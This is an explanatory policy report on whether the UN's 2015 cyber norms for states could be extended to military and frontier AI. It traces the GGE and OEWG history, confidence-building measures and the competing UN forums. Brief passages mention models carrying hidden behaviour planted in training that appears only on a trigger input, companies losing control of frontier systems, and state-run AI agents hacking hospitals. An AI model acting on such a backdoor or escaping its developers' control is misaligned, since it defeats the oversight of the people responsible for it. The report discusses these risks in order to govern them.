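# Extending the UN Cyber Norms of Responsible State Behaviour to AI

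## How the UN cyber norms were made and what they ask of states

Some governments and researchers want the United Nations to agree on voluntary norms for artificial intelligence (AI), as it did for cyberspace. One group of proposals concerns AI in the military domain, the UN's phrase for all military uses of AI, including weapons, targeting and decision support. Another concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, most of which private companies build. Both follow the model of eleven norms on how states should use computer networks, which a small group of government experts recommended in 2015 and all UN member states later accepted. A voluntary norm here is an agreed expectation of how states should behave. It creates no legal duty and does not alter existing international law.

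### From the first resolution to the report of 2025

UN documents use the term "information and communications technologies", or ICTs, where most people would say "cyber". The General Assembly first addressed their effect on international security in a 1998 resolution. In 2001 it asked for a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small UN group of state-appointed experts that reports by consensus, which means any participating state can block a decision. In *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, a history from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026) count six cyber GGEs from 2004 onwards, four of which agreed a substantive report.

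The first of the six expert groups produced nothing. The second, in 2010, only noted that states had no shared understanding of which norms applied to them and recommended that they discuss the question. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) dates the substantive discussion of norms from that report. In 2013 the third group agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace. Just Security, a law and policy journal, called this a breakthrough, though the experts left open how the law applies.

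The fourth group wrote the norms. Its experts came from 20 states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and met for four week-long sessions between July 2014 and June 2015. Their text, published as the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015, A/70/174), leaned towards US ideas. Grigsby recalls in *The 2015 GGE Report* that the press had hailed it for including norms that the US government had been promoting. The experts "noted" a rival code of conduct from China, Russia and four Central Asian states in a single sentence. In December 2015 the General Assembly adopted resolution 70/237 without a vote, calling on all states to be guided by the report.

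The next UN cyber GGE, which met in 2016 and 2017, had much the same brief but failed because its experts could not agree on what to say about self-defence, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict. In 2018 the General Assembly passed two competing resolutions. A resolution sponsored by the United States set up a sixth cyber GGE, and one sponsored by Russia set up an open-ended working group (OEWG), which every member state may join. For over a year the two bodies worked in parallel on nearly the same subject.

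The OEWG and the sixth cyber GGE both agreed on reports in 2021. The OEWG's report mattered more for the standing of the norms, because states that had never had a seat among the experts could now object, and none did. That report treated the 2015 text as, in the words of the United Nations, "an initial framework" to which member states had already agreed. The GGE's report explained what states are expected to do under each of the eleven norms.

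A second cyber OEWG ran from 2021 to 2025 under Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. States delivered 3,210 statements over eleven sessions and agreed on three annual progress reports. On 11 July 2025 they agreed on the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), which reaffirmed the eleven norms and settled the design of a permanent successor.

### What the eleven norms ask

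The letters below are those of the 2015 report. Three of the norms ask states to refrain from something:

- **(c)** States should not knowingly allow their territory to be a base for cyber acts that breach international law.
- **(f)** A state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or impairs the services it provides to the public, where this is contrary to the state's obligations under international law.
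- **(k)** A state should not harm the systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with cyber incidents. Nor should it use its own teams for malicious activity abroad.

The other eight ask states to do something:

- **(a)** Cooperate on measures that make the use of ICTs more stable and secure, and prevent harmful practices.
- **(b)** After an incident, consider all the relevant information, including the wider context, the difficulty of telling who did it, and the extent of the consequences.
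- **(d)** Consider how best to exchange information, assist each other and prosecute criminal and terrorist use of ICTs.
- **(e)** Respect the UN's resolutions on human rights online and on digital privacy.
- **(g)** Protect their own critical infrastructure.
- **(h)** Respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb such attacks when they come from their own territory.
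- **(i)** Take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain for ICT products trustworthy, and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions.
- **(j)** Encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly, and share information about remedies.

Some of the norms ask less of states than they appear to. Norm (f), usually the first that diplomats cite, covers only conduct that already violates a state's legal obligations, and each state decides which of its infrastructure counts as critical. Norms (b) and (d) ask states to "consider" things. Norm (k) is the plainest of the eleven because it names a target that states should not harm and does not refer to other law.

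A voluntary checklist, which the United Nations published in 2024 as part of the second OEWG's third progress report, describes how states would comply with norm (c) during an incident. The affected state notifies the state from whose territory the activity comes. That state acknowledges receipt, which does not mean that it accepts the accusation, and makes every reasonable effort to help establish whether someone has committed a wrongful act. If someone has, it takes reasonable steps within its capacity to end the activity. It is not expected to monitor everything that happens on its networks. States have yet to finalise the checklist, and the final report of 2025 passed it to the next forum.

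### Norms, law and the rest of the framework

Diplomats call the whole body of agreements the framework for responsible state behaviour. It has four parts: international law, the norms, confidence-building measures and capacity-building. Dominioni and Persi Paoli, like the final report, count a shared understanding of the threats as a fifth part.

The 2015 report uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for norms. In its chapter on law, for example, states "must" observe sovereignty and "must not" use proxies to commit wrongful acts. A state that breaches a legal duty has to stop and make reparation, and the injured state may take countermeasures. Disregarding a norm has no such legal consequences, though others can cite the norm to criticise the state's conduct. The experts also wrote that norms "do not seek to limit or prohibit action" that international law otherwise permits, and all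 member states repeated this in 2025. So the norms, including norm (k), do not forbid any operation that the law permits. They do add detail on subjects the UN Charter does not mention, such as emergency response teams and software vulnerabilities. States' acceptance of the norms has not stopped the attacks, and the 2025 final report notes a continuing increase in malicious incidents involving states and others.

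Capacity-building means training, money and technical help for states that could not otherwise carry out the norms. The 2015 experts accepted that developing countries might be unable to apply the norms immediately. States have since treated capacity-building as a condition for meeting the other commitments. In a machine-made transcript of a July 2026 meeting, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), the Dominican Republic's delegate warns that without capacity-building the other commitments would not be put into practice.

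### Confidence-building measures and the contact directory

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a practical step, such as a contact list or an incident notice, that lowers the risk of states misreading each other. The second OEWG adopted eight voluntary global CBMs, four in 2023 and four in 2024. Most involve dialogue between states, exchanges of national strategies and laws, workshops, sharing information on protecting critical infrastructure, or partnerships with companies.

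The first on the list, a global directory of contact points, is the most concrete result of the process. Each state names diplomatic and technical officials whom other governments can reach during an incident. According to Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026), the 2015 cyber GGE proposed the directory, the second OEWG agreed to set it up in 2022, and it opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states. By the time UNIDIR published *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, more than 120 states had joined, over three-fifths of the UN's membership.

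The UN secretariat tests the directory every six months with a "ping", an email that contacts should acknowledge within 24 hours. In March 2025 it also helped run a simulation exercise over four days. These tests show that someone answers, but they are weak evidence of what would happen in a real crisis between hostile governments. States have still not agreed a common template for messages, and some states also objected to any use of the directory to pass political judgement on another state's actions.

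Dominioni's account suggests why the directory succeeded where other measures stalled. Early proposals for exercises and tests won little support as separate measures, but gained it once their sponsors presented them as ways of making the directory work. Proposals for states to reveal more did badly. A few states wanted openness about national cyber capabilities, but the idea won no further support. Others wanted a common glossary of technical terms, but got only an invitation to share national views on terminology.

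### Two ways of working

The cyber GGEs and OEWGs differed in almost everything except their decision rule.

| | Cyber GGEs | Cyber OEWGs |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits in the room | Experts from a limited number of states (20 in 2015), with regard to geographical balance | Any UN member state |
| Who else may speak | No seat for outside organisations; UNIDIR advised the 2015 group as a consultant | In the second OEWG, accredited companies, NGOs and academics, in dedicated sessions |
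| How they decide | Consensus | Consensus |
| What they produced | Reports in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021; the eleven norms; the 2021 guidance on each norm | Final reports in 2021 and 2025; the contact directory; eight global CBMs; the plan for a permanent forum |

The record only partly supports the idea that small groups write norms and large ones spread and apply them. Two of the six cyber GGEs collapsed, and the sixth, also a small group, explained the existing norms without adding any. Both OEWGs reached agreement even though any member state could object. Relations between the major powers also worsened after 2015, so the difference in output may be due as much to timing as to group size. The open format's one clear advantage was wider acceptance of the norms. Kastelic reports that Cuba and Iran questioned their legitimacy early in the second OEWG, but finds no state on record as explicitly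 opposing them.

### Why the list has stayed at eleven

No UN group has added a norm since 2015, although the 2015 experts expected that more might be added. The General Assembly told the second OEWG to develop the norms further "as a priority" and, if necessary, to write new ones. In February 2024 Gafoor invited proposals, and some states and outside organisations sent them, including some on AI. The group's final report records only that several proposals "are still being discussed".

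Kastelic attributes this to a disagreement that lasted all five years. The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Australia, along with the European Union speaking for 37 states, held that the existing norms were enough and that governments should implement them. Pakistan, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria thought voluntary norms were inadequate for the growing threat. Russia and six co-sponsors proposed the outline of a binding convention. The consensus rule let each camp block the other, so the group agreed in its reports only that states could develop new norms while implementing the existing ones.

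States have changed how they read the old norms. Under norm (i), the final report discusses commercial hacking tools and the principle that manufacturers should design security into their products from the start. The 2015 text mentions neither. Reinterpreting the norms avoids reopening the list, but it only works for problems that fit under one of the eleven headings.

### The Global Mechanism

The Global Mechanism is the permanent forum that succeeded the second OEWG. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the General Assembly endorsed its design in resolution 80/16. It reports to the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, and is open to all member states. It works in five-year cycles, each with two two-year phases followed by a review conference. In an ordinary year it holds one week of plenary meetings and one week of meetings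 in two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on capacity-building. It makes all decisions by consensus. Its remit includes possible new norms and, "if appropriate", new binding obligations, so the earlier dispute over these continues in the new forum.

The Global Mechanism's first meetings were mostly about procedure. At the organisational session in March 2026, states elected El Salvador to the chair for two years (Global Partners Digital, 2026). The chair, Ambassador Egriselda López, proposed to appoint the co-facilitators to run the thematic groups. Russia, Iran, China and Belarus replied that all member states should decide this by consensus, according to CADE's *UN ICT security forum discusses procedures amid disagreement over facilitator roles*. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records that the session ended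 without settling the co-facilitators or the agenda.

States made more progress on the agenda at the first substantive plenary, from 20 to 24 July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that they adopted provisional agendas for both the 2026 and 2027 plenaries but disagreed again over the co-facilitators. At least one state objected to 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied for accreditation. A single objection is enough to keep an applicant out, and the state does not have to give a reason.

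The camps' substantive positions had hardly changed. The EU asked for progress in implementing the existing framework, according to its diplomatic service (EEAS, *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session*, 2026). Russia stressed the need for legally binding agreements, according to the Russian association NAMIB (*Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced*, 2026). EU Cyber Direct also sees a drawback in a permanent forum, because it lacks the closing date that pushed states in the OEWG to agree a text. It therefore expects the first cycle to yield practical work, such as turning the directory into a working crisis channel, rather than new norms. The thematic groups, where that work would begin, were due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

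## The case for voluntary UN norms on military and frontier AI

Supporters of repeating the cyber model argue that international law already applies to what states do with AI but leaves gaps, and that a treaty to fill them is not achievable for now. They also argue that states could agree on voluntary norms sooner, and that a forum open to every state would give the norms legitimacy. The effort is most organised on military AI, where the Netherlands and South Korea have taken three resolutions to the General Assembly. The push on frontier AI is newer and is taking place in other forums.

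### From the New Agenda for Peace to a "structured dialogue"

In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published the New Agenda for Peace, a policy brief on international security. He recommended that states develop "norms, rules and principles" for military AI through a multilateral process under the UN, and involve industry, academics and civil society. The 2015 cyber experts had used the same three terms for their recommendations. Guterres also wanted a treaty by 2026, but only on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action.

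The Netherlands and South Korea brought a resolution on the wider subject of military AI to the First Committee in 2024. In the Government of the Netherlands' *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024), Dutch officials explained their reasons by raising questions such as who is responsible when AI makes a mistake and how to prevent a new arms race. The General Assembly adopted the resolution that December as 79/239, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, mainly on uses other than LAWS, and to catalogue existing and emerging proposals for norms.

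In June 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres delivered report A/80/78, which Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin describe in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* as the first by a Secretary-General on military AI. The report catalogues initiatives that governments had already launched, including a US-led political declaration on responsible military use. It surveys ideas but does not offer a draft list of norms, so military AI is roughly where cyber was after the UN expert report of 2010.

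The General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had supported the 2024 text. The new resolution set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, which UNODA describes as open to all member states, the Red Cross, academics, civil society and industry. South Korea told the First Committee that the exchanges were part of a "step-by-step process".

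The exchanges on 15–17 June 2026 were the first UN gathering on military AI as a whole, according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but agreed only that they should keep talking. They came closer to agreement on the forum. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that most states wanted a new, universal UN process and that many saw an OEWG as the obvious choice. Several added that such a group should stick to particular topics, such as CBMs or the design of responsible systems.

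The third Dutch–Korean resolution passed the First Committee on 30 October 2026 with 171 states in favour. The full Assembly votes on committee texts separately. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. This sounds more regular than a single three-day meeting but appears to fall short of an OEWG. The General Assembly gave the second cyber OEWG a fixed term, an instruction to develop norms and a duty to report, whereas a dialogue can run for years without anyone having to agree on a text.

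Timing may explain the caution. Just Security had pointed out that the First Committee would meet in October, before a November conference decided the future of the LAWS talks, and that many states wanted to know that outcome before committing to another process.

### The four premises

Almost nobody at the UN disputes that existing law applies, a point the Dutch delegation repeated in 2025 in *Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*. The gaps are in how to apply it. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions, but it does not specify how long an officer should spend checking a machine's recommendation before approving a strike, or how much testing a targeting system needs. These questions already arise in practice. Klare notes that US forces used a system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran between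 February and April 2026, and that many participants in Geneva feared AI would leave commanders less time for informed judgement. According to Just Security, a multilateral process is valuable because it could specify what the law permits.

With frontier AI the gap is wider. Companies make most of the important decisions, and international law mainly binds states.

The second premise, that a treaty is out of reach, is a political judgement that recent events support. Russia's representative in Geneva rejected any binding measures on military AI. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia in November left open whether future rules on autonomous weapons would be binding. A treaty on frontier AI faces a similar obstacle. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for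 tougher AI* (2026) describes a coalition that called in September for stronger international oversight of the most powerful systems. Neither the United States nor China, home to most of the leading developers, belongs to it. Many states that favour voluntary norms still want a treaty eventually, at least on LAWS, so accepting this premise does not commit them to voluntary norms permanently.

South Korea's step-by-step approach depends on the third premise, that voluntary norms can come sooner. The cyber record gives this premise mixed support. The 2015 experts wrote all eleven norms within a year, but only after several years of discussion. Neither cyber OEWG added any norms, yet many states want the same format for AI. An OEWG on military AI would have to write the norms as well as win acceptance for them. States also don't always agree easily on non-binding texts. Ermert (2026) reports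 in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations at a February 2026 summit on military AI.

The fourth premise, about legitimacy, has the best support from the cyber record, since the open forums won the experts' norms wider acceptance. Just Security argues that a process is universal if every state can take part, even if some choose not to. That answers the objection that the US absence from Geneva would discredit an OEWG, but it does not make the norms useful against a state that stays away. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might draw in the United States and Russia, since each could block anything it disliked. However, the same rule has kept the number of cyber norms at eleven.

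Most of these advocates propose the same kind of forum without citing the cyber norms as their model. The Dutch delegation thanked Burhan Gafoor for chairing the cyber OEWG, then moved on to AI as a separate item. Just Security lists the cyber talks among several recent UN working groups that have left delegations with "process fatigue". The clearest link came from within the cyber process, when Gafoor invited proposals for new norms in 2024 and some of them concerned AI.

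Proposals for frontier AI resemble the cyber model even less. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggests a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared categories of risk, thresholds for disclosure and basic transparency requirements. This is closer to a technical standard than to a rule about how states treat each other. It proposes developing the framework through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all states that covers only non-military AI. Egriselda López was one of the dialogue's two co-chairs in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. López also chairs the Global Mechanism on cyber security.

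### Carrying four cyber norms over to AI

Four of the eleven norms show roughly how much of the 2015 text states could reuse. The author, not the advocates above, made this mapping.

Norm (c), on the misuse of a state's territory, covers only acts that breach international law. Suppose the intelligence service of one state rents servers in a second state and sets AI agents to break into hospitals in a third. The norm transfers well to AI here, because the agents run on machines in a known place and the second and third states could follow the 2024 checklist unchanged. However, the agents may do most of the damage before an official reads the third state's notice.

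Norm (c) works much less well for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. Once a copy is out, it can run in any country, and the state where the developer is located can no longer stop it. The norm also doesn't cover accidents, because a company could lose control of a dangerous model without any state having breached international law. An AI version would need a different trigger, such as foreseeable serious harm across borders, which would commit states to far more than they promised in 2015.

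Norm (f), on critical infrastructure, already covers a state that uses AI agents to hack another state's power grid and shut it down. But the norm applies only to activity that "intentionally" damages infrastructure, and much of the worry in Geneva was about error and haste. A targeting system that mistakes a water plant for an arms depot can lead a commander to destroy critical infrastructure that nobody meant to hit. The law of war already protects civilian objects, so repeating norm (f) for AI would add little. States that want fewer such mistakes would need a norm on testing, or on how much time people have to check a target.

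Norm (i), on supply chains and hidden functions, applies well to military purchases of AI. During training, a supplier or an intruder can plant behaviour in a model that appears only in response to a particular input, much like a hidden function in ordinary software. Arguello's *Executive Summary*, a brief that grew out of the June exchanges, recommends that states investigate suppliers and insist on systems they can audit before they buy military AI. It also warns that buyers can become dependent on a supplier.

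But AI models are harder to check than ordinary software. An inspector can read a program's source code, but nobody can yet reliably predict a model's behaviour from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The part of norm (i) about malicious tools also fits frontier AI badly, because the same general-purpose model can write an attack and repair the flaw that the attack exploits.

When AI finds a flaw in ordinary software, norm (j), on reporting vulnerabilities and sharing remedies, works as it always has. The finder tells the maker, who prepares a fix before the details become public.

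A case from late 2026 is a harder test. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. According to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies in early December to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in touch with the agency. The companies published a joint statement on 5 December that announced no pause. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop attacks, and saw no immediate threat to the public.

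Under norm (j), states should encourage the kind of reporting the companies did. But the norm does not specify who should receive a report. This matters more for a cryptographic method than for ordinary software, because a method often has no single maker and people in many countries may rely on it. The NSA, which protects US communications and intercepts foreign ones, has reasons both to fix a weakness and to keep it quiet. Other governments could cite norm (j) and ask Washington to share remedies, but the norm sets no deadline. Where the remedy is to replace a method everywhere, the work can take years, and early publication could help attackers in the meantime. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because the discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few companies. An AI version of norm (j) would therefore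 have to specify which other governments learn of a serious finding and when, and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to resist that.

### Confidence-building measures for AI

Confidence-building measures avoid some of these problems because states can adopt them without agreeing on what conduct is wrong. The simplest example is an incident notice. If a software fault sends a navy's uncrewed boat into foreign waters, a quick message explaining the malfunction could stop the other side from treating the incursion as an attack. Arguello includes such communication among the measures states should prepare. Incident notices only work if each government knows whom to call, so states also need contact points. They could copy or expand the cyber directory, but the officials it lists handle cyber incidents and may have no authority over a navy's boats. The exchanges in June ended without agreement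 on incident notices or contact points.

States have gone further on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom and France pledged to maintain it in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in November 2024. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against, including the three that had made the 2022 pledge. The UN therefore has no measure that the nuclear-armed states agree on, though the earlier pledge shows that a vote against the resolution does not prove a government wants machines to decide. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* welcomed the resolution, which also asks states to develop confidence-building measures, but noted that its wording does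 not necessarily rule out AI in nuclear command systems.

For frontier AI, an early list came from *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in which Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues reported on a workshop that OpenAI held with a research lab at Berkeley. They discussed six measures:

- hotlines for crises
- sharing information about incidents
- published documents on how a model works and what its limits are
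- labels or watermarks that show where content came from
- joint testing and exercises
- sharing datasets and evaluations

Companies and regulators have since taken up several of these measures. Leading developers routinely publish documents about their models, government AI safety institutes have tested models together, and EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to regulators. These steps make developers more open, but most of them do not help rival governments understand each other's actions in a crisis. A hotline would do so most directly, but it was still a proposal in the autumn of 2026. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) refers to a September plan for the United States and China to set up an alert system for AI problems that could threaten national security.

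According to the same article, UNIDIR is writing voluntary guidelines for firms whose technology ends up in military systems, because their design choices help determine whether those systems are reliable and can operate within the law. The work belongs to a centre that UNIDIR opened in June 2026. Robin Geiss, the institute's head, says all five major nuclear powers have helped fund the centre, including the United States and Russia, which both voted against resolution 80/58.

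## One UN forum or several

Most states at the Geneva exchanges wanted a single, universal UN process for military AI. Others doubt that one forum can handle the subject, and the United States doubts that the UN should handle it at all. The theoretical case for several forums comes from the study of cyberspace. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former US defence official, set it out in 2014, a year before the UN experts finished the eleven norms.

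### Cyber governance as a regime complex

In international relations, a regime is a set of norms on one subject that fit together in some kind of hierarchy. *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* (Nye, 2014) defines a regime complex as a loosely coupled set of regimes. Such a complex falls between a single legal instrument and a collection of unconnected arrangements. Nye's map of cyber governance places the UN cyber GGE among about twenty kinds of institution, including engineers' standards groups, police cooperation, trade bodies, intelligence alliances and the routing decisions of internet companies.

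Nye compares the parts of the complex on four dimensions:

- **Depth:** whether the rules on an issue form a coherent whole.
- **Breadth:** how many states and other actors have accepted them.
- **Fabric:** the mix of state and non-state actors. The fabric is tight where governments are in control and loose where companies or engineers are.
- **Compliance:** how widely actors behave as the norms ask.

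Four of the seven issues that Nye scores show how far apart they are:

| Issue | Depth | Breadth | Fabric | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names and standards | High | High | Loose | High |
| Crime | High | Medium | Mixed | Mixed |
| War and sabotage | Medium | Low | Tight | Low |
| Espionage | Low | Low | Mixed | Low |

Nye expected no single regime "any time soon", mainly because states' interests vary so much from issue to issue. Everyone gains from a connected internet, and no state had found it worthwhile to leave the domain name system. But interests diverge on espionage, which is easy and fairly safe to carry out online. Nye thought a treaty covering the whole field could do harm, because keeping issues only loosely linked lets China and the United States do business online while they disagree about censorship. Small groups of like-minded states can also try out a norm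 and extend it to others later.

Every UN member state has since accepted the eleven norms, but attacks have continued, so Nye was right to score acceptance and compliance separately. The norms also did not replace the rest of the regime complex. The UN dealt with how states should behave towards each other, while other bodies handled technical standards and most police work. The cyber record therefore supports having one UN forum for one issue, but it does not show that a single forum should cover all of AI.

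### The idea applied to AI

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an agency for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and Guterres soon backed the idea. Less than a year later, Klein and Patrick wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the search for a single institution had faded. They expected a regime complex, a loose set of separate institutions, and thought it suited AI for three reasons. The tasks are too different for one body, since explaining the science, widening access and regulating military use need different skills. Separate forums can have separate memberships, some open to every state and others limited to a few capable ones. And a regime complex can start with declarations and voluntary norms before states can agree on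 treaties.

Klein and Patrick also see two drawbacks. Nobody coordinates a regime complex, so it can leave gaps and duplicate work. It also invites forum shopping, in which a state that dislikes one forum moves to a friendlier one or sets up a rival. They treat cyberspace as a warning of how discord between major powers fragments governance, whereas Nye had used it to show how flexible a complex can be. In 2018, after Nye's paper and before theirs, the United States and Russia each sponsored a separate UN cyber group. This was a clear case of forum shopping, but both groups built on the 2015 norms, so the rivalry took up diplomats' time without producing two sets of rules.

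Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, are less sure of either course. A central body can save effort and carry more political weight, but it can also be slow and brittle, and it may have to weaken its rules to attract members. They conclude that many of the trade-offs depend on design. An adaptable, powerful institution with a manageable mandate could do better than several small ones, but states that lock themselves into an inadequate one could end up worse off. An OEWG on everything armed forces do with AI would have a very wide mandate, which is a good reason to choose the narrower topics that several delegations suggested in Geneva.

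By 2026, AI governance already consisted of a variety of young and partly overlapping arrangements, as *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes. Even in Just Security's argument for an OEWG, the group would serve as a "center of gravity" among other forums rather than absorb them.

Having many forums is hardest on small states. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, recalls that a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives in 2024 and found 118 member states, mostly from the global South, absent from them. Adding forums that are open to all does not fully solve this, because a foreign ministry with two people in Geneva cannot follow autonomous weapons, military AI, civilian AI and cyber security at once.

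### Military AI outside the General Assembly

The Netherlands began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to broaden the discussion beyond LAWS and include companies and researchers. Governments met in The Hague in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Just Security reports that some expected the third summit to be the last, but Kenya announced during the Geneva exchanges that it would host a fourth in Nairobi in April 2027. The organisers have not invited Russia since its invasion of Ukraine. All other states may attend, though many do not.

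The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first two summits and also sponsor the UN resolutions, so they are building two tracks at once. They can defend this by arguing that each track attracts people the other does not. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, by Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, digital rights campaigners who followed the Geneva exchanges, reports that most of the big technology companies in the military market took no active part in them. The summits have a better record of getting such companies to attend.

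The second initiative outside the UN is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The more than fifty states that have endorsed it have made a non-binding commitment to test their systems, train the people who use them, review the legality of new capabilities and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This was close to Nye's idea of a club that agrees on norms and then recruits other states. But the United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, and no other government has taken the lead. UN processes also stall, but they depend less on one country's elections.

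### The Global Dialogue and the cyber working group

Civilian AI has its own UN forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* gives their purpose as promoting sustainable development and bridging digital divides. The panel's forty members serve in a personal capacity and summarise the state of research each year without prescribing policy. The experts on the cyber GGEs, by contrast, spoke for governments, so they could recommend norms and expect those governments to uphold them.

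The Global Dialogue looks like the second cyber OEWG because both are open to every state, but otherwise they have little in common:

| | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Second cyber OEWG |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Discuss cooperation on non-military AI and share experience | Develop the norms further and, if necessary, write new ones |
| Membership | All UN member states | All UN member states |
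| Output | A summary by the two co-chairs | Reports that states negotiated line by line |
| Decision rule | None for the summary, which states do not adopt | Consensus |
| Role of companies | Take part alongside governments | Spoke in dedicated sessions, if accredited |

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. States exchange views and the co-chairs write them up, so no government has to commit to anything. That makes the forum easy to join, and companies can speak more freely than they could in the OEWG. The format also prevents the forum from producing norms like those of 2015 unless the General Assembly changes its mandate.

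A dispute over the UN's role in civilian AI followed within months. In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development issues, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (42 according to Russian media). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and notes that the draft leaves out military uses. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

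The draft text is mild. It affirms the UN's role in bringing states together on non-military AI and addresses support for the panel and the Global Dialogue. Most of the objections reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) were procedural. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks there had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also called their objections mainly procedural. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Russia denied that it was creating duplicate processes. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect existing mandates, and Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue.

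Many of the 57 states that voted no support the Global Dialogue, so the 79 to 57 vote was not a count of states for and against UN governance of AI. But it does show how quickly agreement has declined since March 2024, when the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, a US draft with more than 120 co-sponsors, without a vote.

### Frontier AI between two tracks

The UN's Global Dialogue excludes military AI, while the First Committee's process covers only military AI. Companies, however, sell the same general-purpose models to civilian and military customers. A model falls under the Global Dialogue when a bank uses it to draft letters, and under the First Committee's process when a defence ministry uses it to sort intelligence.

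The most serious risks of frontier AI affect international security but do not come from military use. A criminal group might use a model to design a pathogen, a company might lose control of a system it is testing, or a foreign agency might steal a model's weights. The Global Dialogue could discuss all of these as civilian matters, but states set it up to serve development. The military track touches on some of them. According to Joris and colleagues, its thirteen sessions in June covered cyber operations, biological and chemical weapons, and unintended escalation. But that track is about how armed forces use AI, so it does not cover a laboratory accident at a private company.

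The Global Mechanism can take up AI-assisted hacking under the existing cyber norms, and the issue has also reached the Security Council. In November, Microsoft's Frederick Humphries told the Council that the median time from the discovery of a security weakness to a working attack was under 24 hours, according to EconoTimes. But no UN body has a clear mandate to address loss of control. States tried to fill this gap in September when they called for stronger oversight of the most powerful systems. Mills reports that 22 states, led by Finland and Norway, asked for mandatory testing before release and raised the possibility of a new body modelled on the IAEA. The United Kingdom did not join them.

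Joris and colleagues argue that military AI shares its models and suppliers with civilian AI, so states should close the gap by basing military rules on the principles of transparency, accountability and human rights they have already accepted for AI in general, and adding specifically military rules only where needed. UNIDIR's Giacomo Persi Paoli gave delegates similar advice in June, during the single hour scheduled for proposed norms.

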